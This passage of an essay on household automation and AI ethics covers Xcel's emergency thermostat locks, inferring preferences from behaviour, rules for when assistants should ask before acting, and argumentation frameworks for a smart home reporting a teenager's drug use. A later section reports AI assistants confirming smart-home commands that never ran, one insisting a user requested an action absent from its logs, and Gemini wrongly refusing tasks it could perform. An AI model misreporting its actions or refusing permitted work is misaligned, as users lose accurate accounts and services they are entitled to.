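22,190 × 0.20 × 1.33 kW ≈ 5.9 MW

This is a rough estimate. More people would probably have overridden on such a hot day, but even if half had, the figure would be only about 15 MW. If a home draws 3 kW on a hot afternoon, 5.9 MW supplies about 2,000 homes, and Xcel overruled some 4,400 households to get it. That is a respectable trade if the alternative is a blackout, but a poor one if Xcel could have found 6 MW elsewhere. It would have saved as much if one in every 340 of its 1.5 million Colorado customers had cut back by 1.33 kW. In August 2025 Xcel Energy (2025) asked its customers to set their thermostats to 78 °F or higher until ten in the evening, which is roughly the setting it had imposed on Talarico three years earlier.

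Xcel described the failure of Comanche 3 as unexpected. According to a state report cited by The Colorado Sun (2025), Comanche 3 has been out of service for more than 900 days since it opened in 2010, or about one day in six. Xcel could not have known that the unit would fail that Tuesday, but it had good reason to expect failures. This is a criticism of Xcel's planning more than of the lock, because the shortage was real once the unit stopped, whoever was to blame.

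### What members thought they had agreed to

Talarico said he had no idea Xcel could lock the thermostat. To him, an emergency meant danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. But Xcel had disclosed on its website, in a notice 9NEWS found, that system emergencies could on rare occasions trigger an event customers could not override. The Minnesota terms contain a clause on "Mandatory Events", and customers accept those terms by ticking a box on the enrolment page. Utilities ordinarily bind customers at sign-up. EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* (2026) for CPS Energy, a Texas utility, binds them as soon as they apply.

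The evaluation for Xcel Energy suggests that people take in little of this. Guidehouse surveyed new members in September 2020, and only 54 replied. Just 10 per cent expected events during the hours given on the website. More than half expected a change of 2 or 3 °F instead of 4 °F, and 40 per cent expected an e-mail before each event, which the website offered but Xcel did not send. People who misunderstand the usual terms are unlikely to know about a rare exception to them.

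The marketing advice made matters worse. Guidehouse's focus groups found that people hesitated to join because they did not want to give up control, and that several became more interested when they heard they could override an event. Guidehouse therefore advised Xcel to promote customers' control of their devices. In its sample wording, customers could adjust the thermostat "at any time", with no mention of emergencies. Members had also learned from experience to expect this, since every event for six years had allowed an override. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of that year, so this was probably the first summer in the programme for over a quarter of members.

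In Xcel's favour, close to 90 per cent of members surveyed after the 2020 season expected to stay in the programme. Even after a day with no event, at least a third of those surveyed reported a change in comfort, so the utility is not responsible for every complaint about a warm house. But those members were judging a programme they could opt out of on any afternoon by adjusting the thermostat.

Other people in the house may not have agreed to anything. Member households averaged about three occupants in the same survey, so 22,190 enrolments cover roughly 65,000 people, and only one person per home had to tick the box. The Minnesota terms require the enrolled customer to make a reasonable attempt to keep others away from the thermostat. Heat is also much more dangerous for old people, people with heart disease and people on certain medicines, so somebody like Marta's father could become ill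 in a room that his daughter would merely find stuffy.

### Odysseus and the tick box

The obvious philosophical model for a lock is the Ulysses contract, in which a person asks others to hold her to an earlier choice. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told the crew to ignore his pleas to be released. Similarly, a woman with bipolar disorder may ask her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time. Such a request has authority because she foresees that her judgement will fail and wants the restraint for her own sake.

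Neither reason applies to AC Rewards. A member who is too hot at five in the afternoon is not deluded, and she knows things she didn't know when she enrolled, such as how warm the bedroom is, whether the baby is asleep and whether she feels faint. When a person changes her mind because she has better information, her later decision should normally take priority. Xcel also wrote the restraint itself, mainly to benefit the grid.

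A promise is a better model for this agreement. People make promises so that others can rely on them even when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient. A plumber who takes a retainer to be on call cannot refuse to come out because the night is cold. AC Rewards members took money to let the utility adjust their thermostats on the hottest days, when they most want their air conditioning. If a member understood the bargain and only her comfort is at stake, her objection on the day does not cancel her consent.

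Even so, the usual remedy for a broken promise is money. A court may order a singer who walks out on a concert to pay damages, but it does not force her to perform. Xcel could likewise let members override in an emergency and charge them for it. According to Con Edison's *Demand Response FAQ*, some of the New York utility's programmes for businesses impose a penalty or pay less when a customer fails to deliver the promised reduction. A charge only has to discourage most overrides, though it would not supply electricity when it is needed and a rich household might ignore it. The lock itself seems to have saved very few megawatts beyond what an event without one would have.

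Someone who begins to feel ill while her thermostat is locked should be able to end the lock, even if she agreed to it, and it would be wrong to charge her for doing so. Patients in a medical trial may likewise withdraw at any time, however firmly they agreed at the start, because consent to a risk to one's own body has to last as long as the risk does. The account holder also cannot make a promise on behalf of another adult who lives in the house.

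### Conditions for taking away the override

A utility may therefore lock a thermostat only if the person who enrolled knew it could happen, the temperature stays within the limits she accepted, and anyone in danger can override the lock. Each requirement can be written as a rule and compared with what Xcel did.

To warn members clearly at enrolment, Xcel should ask a separate question, such as "May we lock your thermostat for up to three hours in a grid emergency?", and pay extra to those who say yes. A notice on a website and a clause in the terms are far from adequate. If most members refused, Xcel would learn that it had been relying on consent they never gave.

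A time limit matters because a house keeps warming while the cooling is reduced. Guidehouse found that satisfaction was lowest on the day after a six-hour event, and advised Xcel Energy to keep events to four hours if possible. Xcel replied in April 2022 that it would monitor duration and consider staggering events. The Minnesota terms set no maximum length for mandatory events.

The temperature ceiling should apply to the air temperature in the room. Adding 4 °F to every setpoint moves a 72 °F setting to 76 °F and an 80 °F setting to 84 °F, so without a ceiling the households that were saving the most end up the hottest. Guidehouse suggested a threshold, and Xcel replied that it had already introduced some. Four months later, customers reported 88 °F. Perhaps they misread the display, the thresholds covered only the setpoint, or the emergency event bypassed the thresholds. A ceiling on room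 temperature would reduce savings somewhat, mainly in badly insulated homes, but those homes become unsafe first.

Xcel could exempt customers with a medical certificate from locks, since they already receive advance notice of planned power shutoffs (Empower Our Future, 2025). But that list would miss someone who came down with a fever that morning, so the thermostat also needs a release that residents can use without proof of illness. Some people would lie to use it, but a few dishonest overrides do less harm than one person with heatstroke, and the lock would still save about 3 MW if half of those who wanted to override did so.

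Residents also need notice. Under the Minnesota terms, Xcel notifies the customer of a mandatory event by e-mail. In the 2020 survey, 66 per cent of members who knew about events had learned of them from the thermostat's display, and only 21 per cent from an advance message in the app. The display is the better place for a notice because anyone in the room can read it. It should say why the thermostat is locked, when the lock ends and how to release it. Talarico saw a message that gave the reason, but the lock had no release.

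The Minnesota terms do set a good condition for locking thermostats. Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert as defined by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Such an alert means that a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. This prevents a company from locking thermostats just to avoid buying expensive power. If Colorado's rules were similar, the lock of 30 August was a defensible response to a shortage. Even so, many members had consented without understanding what they were agreeing to, and someone who was ill had no way to override the lock.

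### Overrides and exemptions in 2025 and 2026

The pressure on Colorado's grid has grown since. Comanche 3 broke down again in August 2025, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in March that repair delays had increased the expected summer shortfall from 77 to 492 MW. Covering that shortfall would take about 370,000 thermostats at 1.33 kW each.

AC Rewards now makes a stronger promise than it did in 2022. As of August 2026, the enrolment page that EnergyHub runs for Xcel said that members "stay in complete control" and can opt out of "any event, any time". The page does not mention emergency locks, and Xcel Energy's *Program FAQs* for Minnesota cover neither emergencies nor medical exemptions. The promise is welcome if Xcel has given up locking thermostats, but if its terms still allow locks, the page is more misleading than the old website, which at least mentioned the exception. Google,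 which makes Nest thermostats, told Xcel customers in 2024 that they would always remain in control, but also warned of "critical" events at any time of day without explaining whether customers could override them.

Other programmes have different rules. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* (2025) limits changes to between 1 and 3 degrees and promises that the utility will never override a customer's decision to opt out. In Kentucky, EnergyHub's 2024 terms let customers override at any time but allow emergency events without notice. Colorado Springs Utilities asks applicants in 2026 whether they will accept "brief, small thermostat adjustments" on days of high demand or in a system emergency. Telling people about emergencies before they join is good, but a single yes covers both situations. EnergyHub's terms for the same programme also define an adjustment much more broadly,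 to include changes to the device's mode, setpoint "or other settings".

Many utilities threaten to remove customers instead of locking their thermostats. Efficiency Works (2026), a programme in Colorado, reserves the right to drop customers who do not meet its minimum participation requirements. Xcel Energy told South Dakota's regulator in 2019 that it could remove customers who abused the opt-out, and Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) adds that anyone who left within 12 months would lose the joining credit, which was $75 at the time. The threat of removal is fairer than a lock because the household still makes the decision. But it penalises a frail customer who overrides every event for good medical reasons, unless the utility asks why before removing her.

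Protections for customers with medical needs have developed mainly around power cuts, and they are patchy even there. Xcel gives medical-device users advance notice of shutoffs, but roughly 35 of Colorado's 52 energy providers had no way of sending such notices in January 2026, according to a policy advocate cited in KOAA's *Xcel Energy offers backup battery rebates and advanced shutoff notices* (2026).

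## Household assistants that learn preferences and act without asking

Xcel's locked thermostats followed an instruction from a utility. Other devices infer what to do from the household's behavior. In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed an "ethics bot", a program that would infer a person's moral preferences from her conduct and pass them to all her devices. Nobody sells a complete ethics bot, but home assistants in 2026 store users' preferences and can control heating, lights and blinds, so it matters how much evidence of a person's preferences a device should have before it acts without asking.

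### One moral profile for every device

The Etzionis' ethics bot would read public information about a person and the data on her own computers. In their example, a person buys recycled paper, drives a hybrid car, gives money to an environmental group, prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. The bot infers that she cares a great deal about the environment, and instructs her driverless car to buy cleaner fuel and run the air conditioning only in hot weather. The Etzionis believe that people bring the same basic values to everything they do, so one profile would work for the car, the thermostat and other devices. The bot would update the profile regularly, and the owner could override the bot at any time.

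The Etzionis base much of their case on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Devices can be made to obey the law, but the law leaves most moral questions open. Settling the rest by polling a community is difficult because people belong to several communities at once, and those who agree that the environment needs protecting disagree about how long a car may idle. Poll results also shift with the wording, the order of the questions and the person asking, and the same people often answer differently when asked again. The Etzionis accept that polls may be unavoidable for equipment a whole community shares, such as street cameras that detect uncivil behaviour.

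The other alternative is to let each owner choose from a menu. Facebook offered five main privacy settings, and people complained that they were too complicated. A Google representative then talked about offering up to a hundred. The Etzionis expect that if every device in the house had a menu like that, people would tire and give up, or look at one or two features and ignore the others, as car buyers do when they compare only price and fuel consumption. The thermostat evidence supports them, since most of Ecobee's users in Ontario never moved a slider after first setting it. But this shows only that a bot would be less tiring than a menu, not that it would be right about its owner.

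The Etzionis' working example is the Nest thermostat, which monitored a household for a week, inferred its preferred temperatures and saved energy when a motion sensor found nobody at home. They count this as a very simple ethics bot because it assesses people's preferences and applies them to the heating. The example is unconvincing because a liking for 21 °C is hardly a moral value, and the thermostat cannot distinguish a family that keeps the heating low to protect the climate from one that is short of money. After a pay rise, the second family might want more heat while the first might not. The Etzionis also report that when Nest set temperatures up to two degrees away from what people preferred, in order to save energy, many rejected the setting. They take this as proof that the override works. It does prove that, but it also shows how easily a company's own aims can get into a profile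 that supposedly belongs to the user.

### Three warm nights

Inferring a value from conduct is a matter of probability, and an invented case shows how it can go wrong. A heating program is trying to find out whether a woman called Ines values saving energy or values comfort. It starts with even odds. People who value saving turn the heat up at night with probability 0.2, and people who value comfort do so with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, each night on which Ines turns up the heat multiplies the odds in favour of comfort by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. After three such nights,

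odds = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 27/28 ≈ 96 per cent for comfort

In fact, Ines had a sick child. The program went wrong by treating the three nights as three separate pieces of evidence, when one fever explains them all. Suppose it had allowed a 5 per cent chance that somebody was ill throughout, and assumed that anyone with an invalid in the house turns up the heat with probability 0.9 a night. The probability of three warm nights is then

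- if she values saving: 0.95 × 0.2³ + 0.05 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.044
- if she values comfort: 0.95 × 0.6³ + 0.05 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.242

The odds fall to about 5.5 to 1, and the probability of comfort falls to 85 per cent. A better model helps, but only with causes its designers thought of. The designers might include illness but forget guests, a broken window or a grandmother who has moved in.

More data helps too. Once the child recovers, each night Ines leaves the heating alone halves the odds, so five ordinary nights bring 27 to 1 down to slightly less than even. A thermostat that keeps learning will correct itself within about a week. Under the Etzionis' scheme, though, the mistake would also have reached the car, which for those few days would have taken instructions from a profile in which Ines did not care much about energy.

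The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 also have to be estimated, usually from other people's behaviour. Chandra and Navneet (2025), in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, review the literature on household agents and warn that systems trained on neurotypical behaviour interpret neurodivergent people poorly and make unhelpful decisions for them. The program would treat someone who keeps her bedroom hot because she cannot bear heavy blankets the same as someone who doesn't mind wasting gas.

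The two hypotheses can also both be true. Ines may value saving energy and still think a feverish child is a good reason to use more. Most people's values have exceptions like this, which they would recognise at once but would struggle to list in advance.

### What conduct says about values

The Etzionis answer the complaint that conduct misleads by pointing out that stated attitudes predict conduct poorly and that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. A man may tell an interviewer that he goes to church regularly, while his movements show that he often plays golf at that hour and parks at the church only a few times a year.

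If a man says on a questionnaire that he goes to church, but his car's parking record suggests he doesn't, that is a good reason to distrust questionnaires for predicting what he will do next Sunday. But an ethics bot is meant to instruct devices as he would want, and the mismatch is weaker evidence of what he wants. Given the same parking record, he could have lied to make a good impression, or he could just as well believe he ought to go and feel bad every week about not going.

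Two of the Etzionis' own proposals work only if people's judgement can overrule the record of their past conduct. They suggest that a driver could set the bot to mute his horn if he blows it long, hard and often. A program that learned from conduct alone would conclude that he likes blowing it. They also imagine a man who learns from the bot that he has given less to charity over ten years than he thought, and who tells his financial software to give more, rejecting the preference that his conduct revealed. Both ideas are sensible, and both depend on asking people what they want to be like, which is a kind of evidence the Etzionis consider inferior.

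The result may not deserve to be called ethics. If the bot infers that its owner mainly pursues her own interest, it would instruct her devices to ignore how a seller treats its workers, and to donate to charity only when she gains a tax benefit or goodwill. The Etzionis accept this because they want each person to define the good for herself. That seems tolerable when she alone bears the consequences, but much less so when her profile also controls the heating for a parent or a lodger.

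Assistants that learn preferences also reduce their users' privacy. The Etzionis reply that data brokers already hold up to 1,500 items on a person, so she loses little by using the same information for her own purposes, and that nobody would have to own an ethics bot. But the bot would add conclusions about its owner to that data, such as that she is mean or quick-tempered. The Etzionis expect calls for laws that protect these profiles like medical records. Chandra and Navneet regard the conflict with privacy as inherent, because an assistant needs to understand people's routines and even their emotional states to anticipate their wishes.

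The Etzionis conclude that even a weak ethics bot is better than none, since people cannot guide so many devices without help. They overlook that a device can more easily get guidance by asking the user when it is in doubt. A device that asks would also need less data.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a rule for when software should ask before acting, used in a Microsoft Research program called LookOut. Whenever the user opened an e-mail, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it, using a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Based on this estimate, the program did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or filled in an appointment for her to check.

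Horvitz's rule compares expected values, like the rule for Marta's thermostat, but adds asking as a third option. The device picks the option with the highest expected value for the user, given the probability *p* that she wants the action. Horvitz measures value from 0 to 1, but the rule works on any common scale. Suppose that changing the heating is worth 10 to Ines if she wants it and −30 if she doesn't, because she wakes up too hot and has to find out why. Being asked is worth 8 to her if she wants the change and −1 if she doesn't.

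| Option | If wanted | If not wanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −30 | 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30 |
| Ask | 8 | −1 | 9*p* − 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 1/9 (about 0.11), and acting is better than asking only when *p* is above 29/31 (about 0.94). The device should ask when *p* is between these values. The range is wide because skipping the question gains Ines 2 if the device is right but loses her 29 if it is wrong.

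This applies to the three warm nights if we take "values comfort" to mean "wants warmer nights from now on". The program that doesn't account for illness gives this a probability of 96 per cent, so it permanently raises the night temperature without asking Ines. The program that does account for illness gives it 85 per cent, so it asks her, and she says no.

Suppose questions are more annoying, perhaps because they come as a loud chime at midnight, and are worth 4 if Ines wants the change and −4 if she doesn't. The device should then ask only when the probability that she wants the change is between 0.50 and 0.81. It used to ask at both 0.30 and 0.85. Now it does nothing at 0.30, so Ines loses some help she might have wanted, and it acts at 0.85, although it will be wrong 15 times in 100. If an unwanted question is worth −12 instead of −4, asking is never the best option, and the device switches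 straight from doing nothing to acting at 0.75.

Designers have long wanted ambient devices to be unobtrusive. A designer who counts every question as an intrusion will build a device that asks less, and by this rule the device will also act on weaker evidence. The user may not notice, because a silent device looks much the same whether it is holding back or has just made a decision for her. Ines would gain more from better questions than from fewer questions, since at 0.85 acting is worth 4.0 to her, while an easy question would have been worth 6.65.

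LookOut had several ways of making its questions less disruptive. If the user was busy, it withdrew the question after a wait, which was longer when she was more likely to want help. Horvitz's team also measured how long people read a message before accepting an offer of help, and found that LookOut should wait longer to make the offer when the message was longer. When the program could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Users could also set the two probability thresholds themselves, though few are likely to do so.

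The thresholds should move with the circumstances as well. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action costs more when somebody is concentrating on another task, which raises the probability needed before acting, and that a missed action costs more when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. What is at stake matters most of all. Here are three household actions, with the same value of 10 if wanted but different invented losses if not:

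| Action | Loss if unwanted | Ask between, if questions are easy | Ask between, if questions are annoying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 2 | 0.11 and 0.33 | never (act above 0.17) |
| Change the heating | 30 | 0.11 and 0.94 | 0.50 and 0.81 |
| Unlock the front door | 1,000 | 0.11 and 0.998 | 0.50 and 0.994 |

The rule depends on an accurate probability. A program that is 95 per cent confident but right only 80 per cent of the time will change Ines's heating without asking, for an average gain of 2, when asking would have gained her 6.2. For the front door, the program would have to distinguish reliably between 98 per cent and 99.8 per cent, which is a lot to expect. A flat ban on unlocking doors without confirmation is safer than a very high threshold.

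Horvitz was also writing about one person at her own computer, but a household device can affect people who weren't consulted. If the thermostat sends a request to Marta's phone to turn the heating down at three in the afternoon, she can approve it from her office, but her father, who is at home, will feel the change.

### What assistants ask about in 2026

Google's Gemini for Home, Amazon's Alexa+ and LG's ThinQ Claw accept ordinary speech or chat instead of fixed commands, so people can be vague. In Google's examples for its phone app, "The sun is too bright in the living room" closes the blinds, and a request for a good sleeping temperature leaves the software to choose the number. Seymour (2020) observes in *A Design Philosophy for Agents in the Smart Home* that such under-specified requests leave the device to infer what the user really needs. So even when someone gives an order, the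 assistant may have to decide much of what to do.

Google's strictest limits on Gemini concern security. In the phone app, Gemini does not unlock doors or perform security actions that need a PIN, and instead sends the user to the Google Home app. Google also describes home controls as a convenience and tells people not to rely on Gemini where somebody could get hurt if a device failed to start or stop. But the page that gives this warning also lists thermostats, heaters and air conditioners among the devices Gemini can run, so Google in effect leaves owners to notice when somebody's health depends on one of these devices.

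This year, Google has removed some of Gemini's questions and added others. In its April release notes, Google (2026) announced that Gemini had become better at telling a new command from a follow-up, which cuts unnecessary questions. In November, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), Gemini began to ask "Which bedroom?" instead of guessing when several devices fit a request. The changes are compatible because a good assistant should ask only about what it can't work out. But "Which bedroom?" only settles where to act, and Gemini could still choose a poor temperature for whoever sleeps there.

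Some of Google's newer features act without asking because the owner has given the instruction beforehand. Since May, owners have been able to describe an event, such as "raccoon near trash bin" or "car door left open", and have other devices in the home respond when a camera recognises it. Google soundly advises people to describe only what the camera can clearly see. This rules out "everybody has gone out", which Marta's thermostat wrongly inferred from an empty hall. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) adds that, with the November update, outside AI assistants connected to Google Home can create and manage household routines. Because one program can now write standing instructions for others, the owner needs some way to find out what it wrote.

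LG's assistant, ThinQ Claw, comes closest to Horvitz's middle option. *"I'm heading home now"—and the house starts moving* (Lim, 2026) describes a demonstration at the IFA trade fair in Berlin in September. After a user messaged that she was on her way home, ThinQ Claw estimated that she would arrive in about 50 minutes, retrieved her usual temperature, and proposed setting the air conditioner to 26 °C and switching on the air purifier. The appliances started once she agreed. LG aimed to test the assistant in South Korea that month and launch it before the end of the year. LG Electronics (2026) says more loosely that the product can "recommend (or help initiate)" suitable actions, which could allow it to act with fewer approvals than in the demonstration.

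Asking for approval protects people only if the question covers what matters. Lim also describes ThinQ Claw finding a four-day family trip to Vietnam in the calendar and offering to put the appliances into energy-saving mode and pause the usual automations. If the user agrees, it turns off the lights and television and switches to a mode for an empty home. Suppose Marta takes that trip and her father stays behind. She taps yes at the airport, and the flat switches to empty-home mode with him still in it. "Is anyone staying at home?" would be a more useful question than "Shall I save energy?" and would take no longer to answer.

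### Confirming things that never happened

Asking users before acting does little good if the assistant then falsely reports what it did. In early September, dozens of smartwatch users complained that Gemini confirmed their commands but their lights, air conditioners or vacuum cleaners did not respond, according to Android Authority's *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (2026). The same commands worked from a phone or a speaker. Google said it had fixed the fault. Two weeks later, Horne (2026) reported in *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that some drivers were getting refusals for commands that had worked for months.

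SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* reports that when its reviewer told Gemini to turn on the lights, nothing happened about a quarter of the time, though Gemini often responded that it had turned them on. Some Alexa+ users have had the same problem. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* describes one who asked for a light to go off in ten minutes. Alexa+ confirmed the routine, but the light stayed on.

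This evidence consists of complaints and one informal test, and people seldom go online to report that a device worked, so it shows that false confirmations happen but not how often. The figure of a quarter may reflect one reviewer's wiring as much as Google's software. Google has also worked on the opposite error, and announced in May that Gemini now wrongly refused fewer tasks it could perform. In November, Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, still listed simple tasks such as switching off the bedroom lights among Google Home's recurring problems. Two weeks later, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, found that some users were starting to like the assistant more, particularly because it had become faster.

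A false confirmation is worse than an error message because the user doesn't know she needs to operate the switch herself. By the reviewer's figure, 75 of every 100 commands work. If the assistant confirms all of these and also half of the 25 that fail, then 75 of its 87.5 confirmations, or 86 per cent, are true. The false ones hardly matter for a lamp in the same room, because the user can see whether it came on. But if Marta turns up her father's heating from her office, she can't see whether it worked, and roughly one confirmation in seven will be false, leaving him cold.

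A likely reason for such errors is that a language-model assistant sends the command and writes the reply as separate tasks, so it can say "Done" even if the command never reached the device. The obvious remedy is to check the device's state before confirming, and to report a failure if it has not changed. This adds a short delay, which may not appeal to a company whose customers have complained about slowness, but people would surely accept an extra second for a heater.

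Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* describes an Alexa+ user who found a light on that nobody had asked for. When the user asked why, the assistant replied that the user had requested it at 8:38 p.m., and it maintained this even though it could find no such command in its logs. The story comes from a single Reddit post and involved only a lamp. But if it had been an electric heater that started a fire, the assistant's account would have made the resident seem responsible.

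Chandra and Navneet describe an ideal in which people decide when to hand over control and can always take it back. That requires an accurate record, so the maker should log what triggered each action and what the device then did. The system that carries out commands should produce this log, not the language model that talks about them. The Etzionis wanted a second layer of AI programs to audit the first. An engineer could build a very limited version of this, which compares the assistant's replies with the log, without first working out anyone's moral values.

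The maker also bears most of the responsibility for unasked actions, because its designers decide how the device weighs the harm of an unwanted action against the annoyance of a question. An owner who switches on a learning feature shares that responsibility if she knew what the feature would do, but a resident who never saw the settings does not.

By default, an assistant should ask before it turns something it has noticed into a standing instruction. It can adjust tonight's heating on a reasonable guess, since a mistake lasts one night. A mistaken decision to make every night warmer would last longer, and such decisions come up rarely enough that asking would not be a nuisance. The assistant should also share what it learns about the heating with other devices only if the owner agrees. In Ines's case, it would have asked once, on the fourth morning, "You've turned the heat up three nights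 running. Should I keep it warmer from now on?"

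## A smart home that detects a teenager's drug use

A household device may receive instructions from several parties, including the family that lives with it, the company that made it and the state whose laws apply to it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) examines a case in which these instructions conflict. A family's home has indoor cameras, air conditioning and sensors that check the air for dangers such as carbon monoxide. The house detects clear signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing it is illegal. It can do nothing, tell only the parents, or tell the police as well.

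Ines's heating program went wrong because it lacked information about what one person wanted. Here, even complete information about what everyone wants could leave it unclear what the house should do, because the parents want to handle the matter themselves and the law, as the example states it, requires a call to the police.

### Five arguments about one phone call

The proposed system is named after Jiminy Cricket, the insect who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The parties can't all be present for every decision a house makes, so each supplies its rules in advance, along with the values those rules serve.

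The parents supply three rules. The first, which serves health, is that a child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly. The second, which serves responsibility, is that the house should tell the parents if a child behaves badly. The third, which serves autonomy, is that the house should not tell the police once the parents know. The teenager supplies no rules, but objects that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal. The maker wants to obey the law and benefit its customers. It takes benefiting them to mean protecting their privacy by not reporting them to the police unless the law requires it. The law has two rules, that a minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally and that illegal behaviour should be reported to the police.

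The system combines these rules with the house's observations to build arguments. Two arguments attack each other when their conclusions conflict. An argument can also attack a single step in another. For example, the teenager's argument attacks the claim that the smoking is illegal.

| Argument | Source | Claim | Values served | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't call the police, because the parents will know | Health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
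| B | Law | Call the police | Health, legality | A and C |
| C | Maker | Don't call the police on a customer | Good to consumers, privacy | B |
| D | Teenager | Medical smoking isn't illegal | None | B |
| E | The house's observations | The smoking is recreational | None | D |

Next, the system looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack that argument in return. Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. The remaining dispute is over whether to call the police, with B on one side and A and C on the other. The largest acceptable sets are {B, E}, under which the house calls the police, and {A, C, E}, under which it leaves the matter to the parents. Nothing attacks the parents' rule that the house should tell them, so they find out in both cases.

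The outcome depends heavily on E. If the house had no evidence about why the teenager was smoking, nothing would attack D, and D would eliminate B. The only set left would be {A, C, D}, so the house would not call the police, however anyone ranked the values. But it is hard to imagine a sensor that could show that smoking is recreational, so somebody has to decide whether the house presumes a medical purpose until something disproves it. That presumption can settle the case before the values are considered.

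### How the ranking decides

To choose between the two sets, the system compares the values they serve. {B, E} serves legality and health. {A, C, E} serves responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and, again, health. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking:

legality > responsibility > privacy > autonomy > good to consumers > health

Ranking single values does not yet rank sets of them, so the system also needs a comparison rule. There are two candidates. For two sets of values *V* and *W*:

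- under the "democratic" rule, *V* ranks at least as high as *W* if, for every value in *W*, there is a value in *V* that is at least as high
- under the "elitist" rule, *V* ranks at least as high as *W* if *W* contains some value that no value in *V* falls below

When the values are ranked in a single order, as they are here, the democratic rule amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule to comparing the lowest. The democratic rule selects the police because legality ranks above responsibility. The elitist rule produces a tie because both sets contain health, the lowest value.

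Small changes to the ranking change the result:

| Ranking, from highest to lowest | Democratic rule | Elitist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, consumers, health | Police | Tie |
| Responsibility, legality, privacy, autonomy, consumers, health | Parents | Tie |
| Responsibility, legality, privacy, autonomy, health, consumers | Parents | Police |
| Responsibility, privacy, autonomy, consumers, health, legality | Parents | Parents |

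Moving responsibility above legality is enough to avoid involving the police under the democratic rule. In the third row, the two rules produce opposite results from the same ranking.

There are 720 ways to rank six values. Under the democratic rule, the home calls the police in the 120 rankings that put legality first and leaves the matter to the parents in 480. The other 120, which put health first, produce a tie. Under the elitist rule, the home calls the police in 480 rankings and leaves the matter to the parents in 120, with ties in the other 120. The numbers swap because the case against calling the police rests on five values and the case for it on only two, so the larger set is more likely to contain both the highest value and the lowest. Under the elitist rule, the parents and the maker can lose because they mentioned one extra consideration that nobody thinks very important, but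 even a weak reason should not count against the side that offers it. The democratic rule is flawed because it ignores every value below the highest. Neither rule accounts for how serious the situation is, so one joint and a bedroom full of drugs for sale would both count as "legality".

Liao and colleagues say that the winning set reaches "the maximal extent of agreement" over the values. This is generous, because the house calls the police even though two of the three parties oppose it. Liao and colleagues also say that they do not want a system that always puts the law above the maker's image. But with legality at the top, the democratic rule puts the law first whenever legality supports only one side.

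### Who fixes the ranking

The system leaves the moral question to whoever sets the ranking and picks the comparison rule. Liao and colleagues treat the ranking as given, but suggest that users could set it themselves in a system that cannot do much damage, such as a smart home, which is much less dangerous than an aircraft's autopilot. They also expect certification authorities to provide values and priorities when approving products for sale.

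These two sources would probably produce opposite results. Most parents would put responsibility or autonomy first, and the house would then do what they would have told it to do. A state authority might well put legality first, and the house would then call the police. The system can explain its decision by listing the winning argument, the arguments it defeated and the observation it started from. But parents whose house has called the police will mainly want to know why legality came first. They would have to ask the person who ranked it first, who also bears much of the responsibility for the call.

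Users and makers would have to write down their rules, and Liao and colleagues describe the form of these documents as an open problem. Many people never change even a thermostat's defaults, so few families are likely to draft a moral code for their house. The rest would accept the maker's sample rules, and the maker would end up writing the family's rules as well as its own. A party that writes its rules after seeing everyone else's may also gain an unfair advantage, a problem Liao and colleagues leave for future work.

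The teenager is the worst represented. In the ranking, "autonomy" means her parents' freedom to deal with her, and the privacy rule comes from the manufacturer. Her only objection is about medicine, and a single observation is enough to dismiss it. A rule such as "speak to the person in the room first" would represent her better.

*Developing a roadmap for the moral programming of smart technology* (Wernaart, 2021) offers a way to decide who should have this authority. Following the philosopher Jason Millar, Wernaart lets engineers settle low-stakes questions. When the stakes are higher, users should decide if the effects fall mainly on them, and lawmakers should decide if the effects fall on society. On this view, the household should decide whether a house tells parents about smoking, although "the user" here is a family whose members disagree. Lawmakers should decide whether a company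 may sell houses that inform on their residents, because the same setting in a million homes would change how a country polices its citizens. Wernaart notes that many low-stakes decisions can add up to a high-stakes one, which is a good reason not to leave these decisions to a product team.

### Priorities that depend on the situation

The 2023 version of the system has no fixed ranking of values. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) sets out four steps, each of which may remove the conflict. Its example is a smart speaker whose recordings reveal a danger to many lives. Under the user's rules, the speaker should protect privacy but also report grave dangers. The maker's rule is to collect recordings without permission when such a danger appears. The legal rules require the speaker to comply with the law, and businesses in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data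 protection regulation.

1. The system considers each party's rules separately. In the example, the three parties' recommendations all conflict.
2. It puts everyone's arguments together and looks for sets that can stand. Two remain: either the speaker protects privacy, or it collects recordings and reports the danger.
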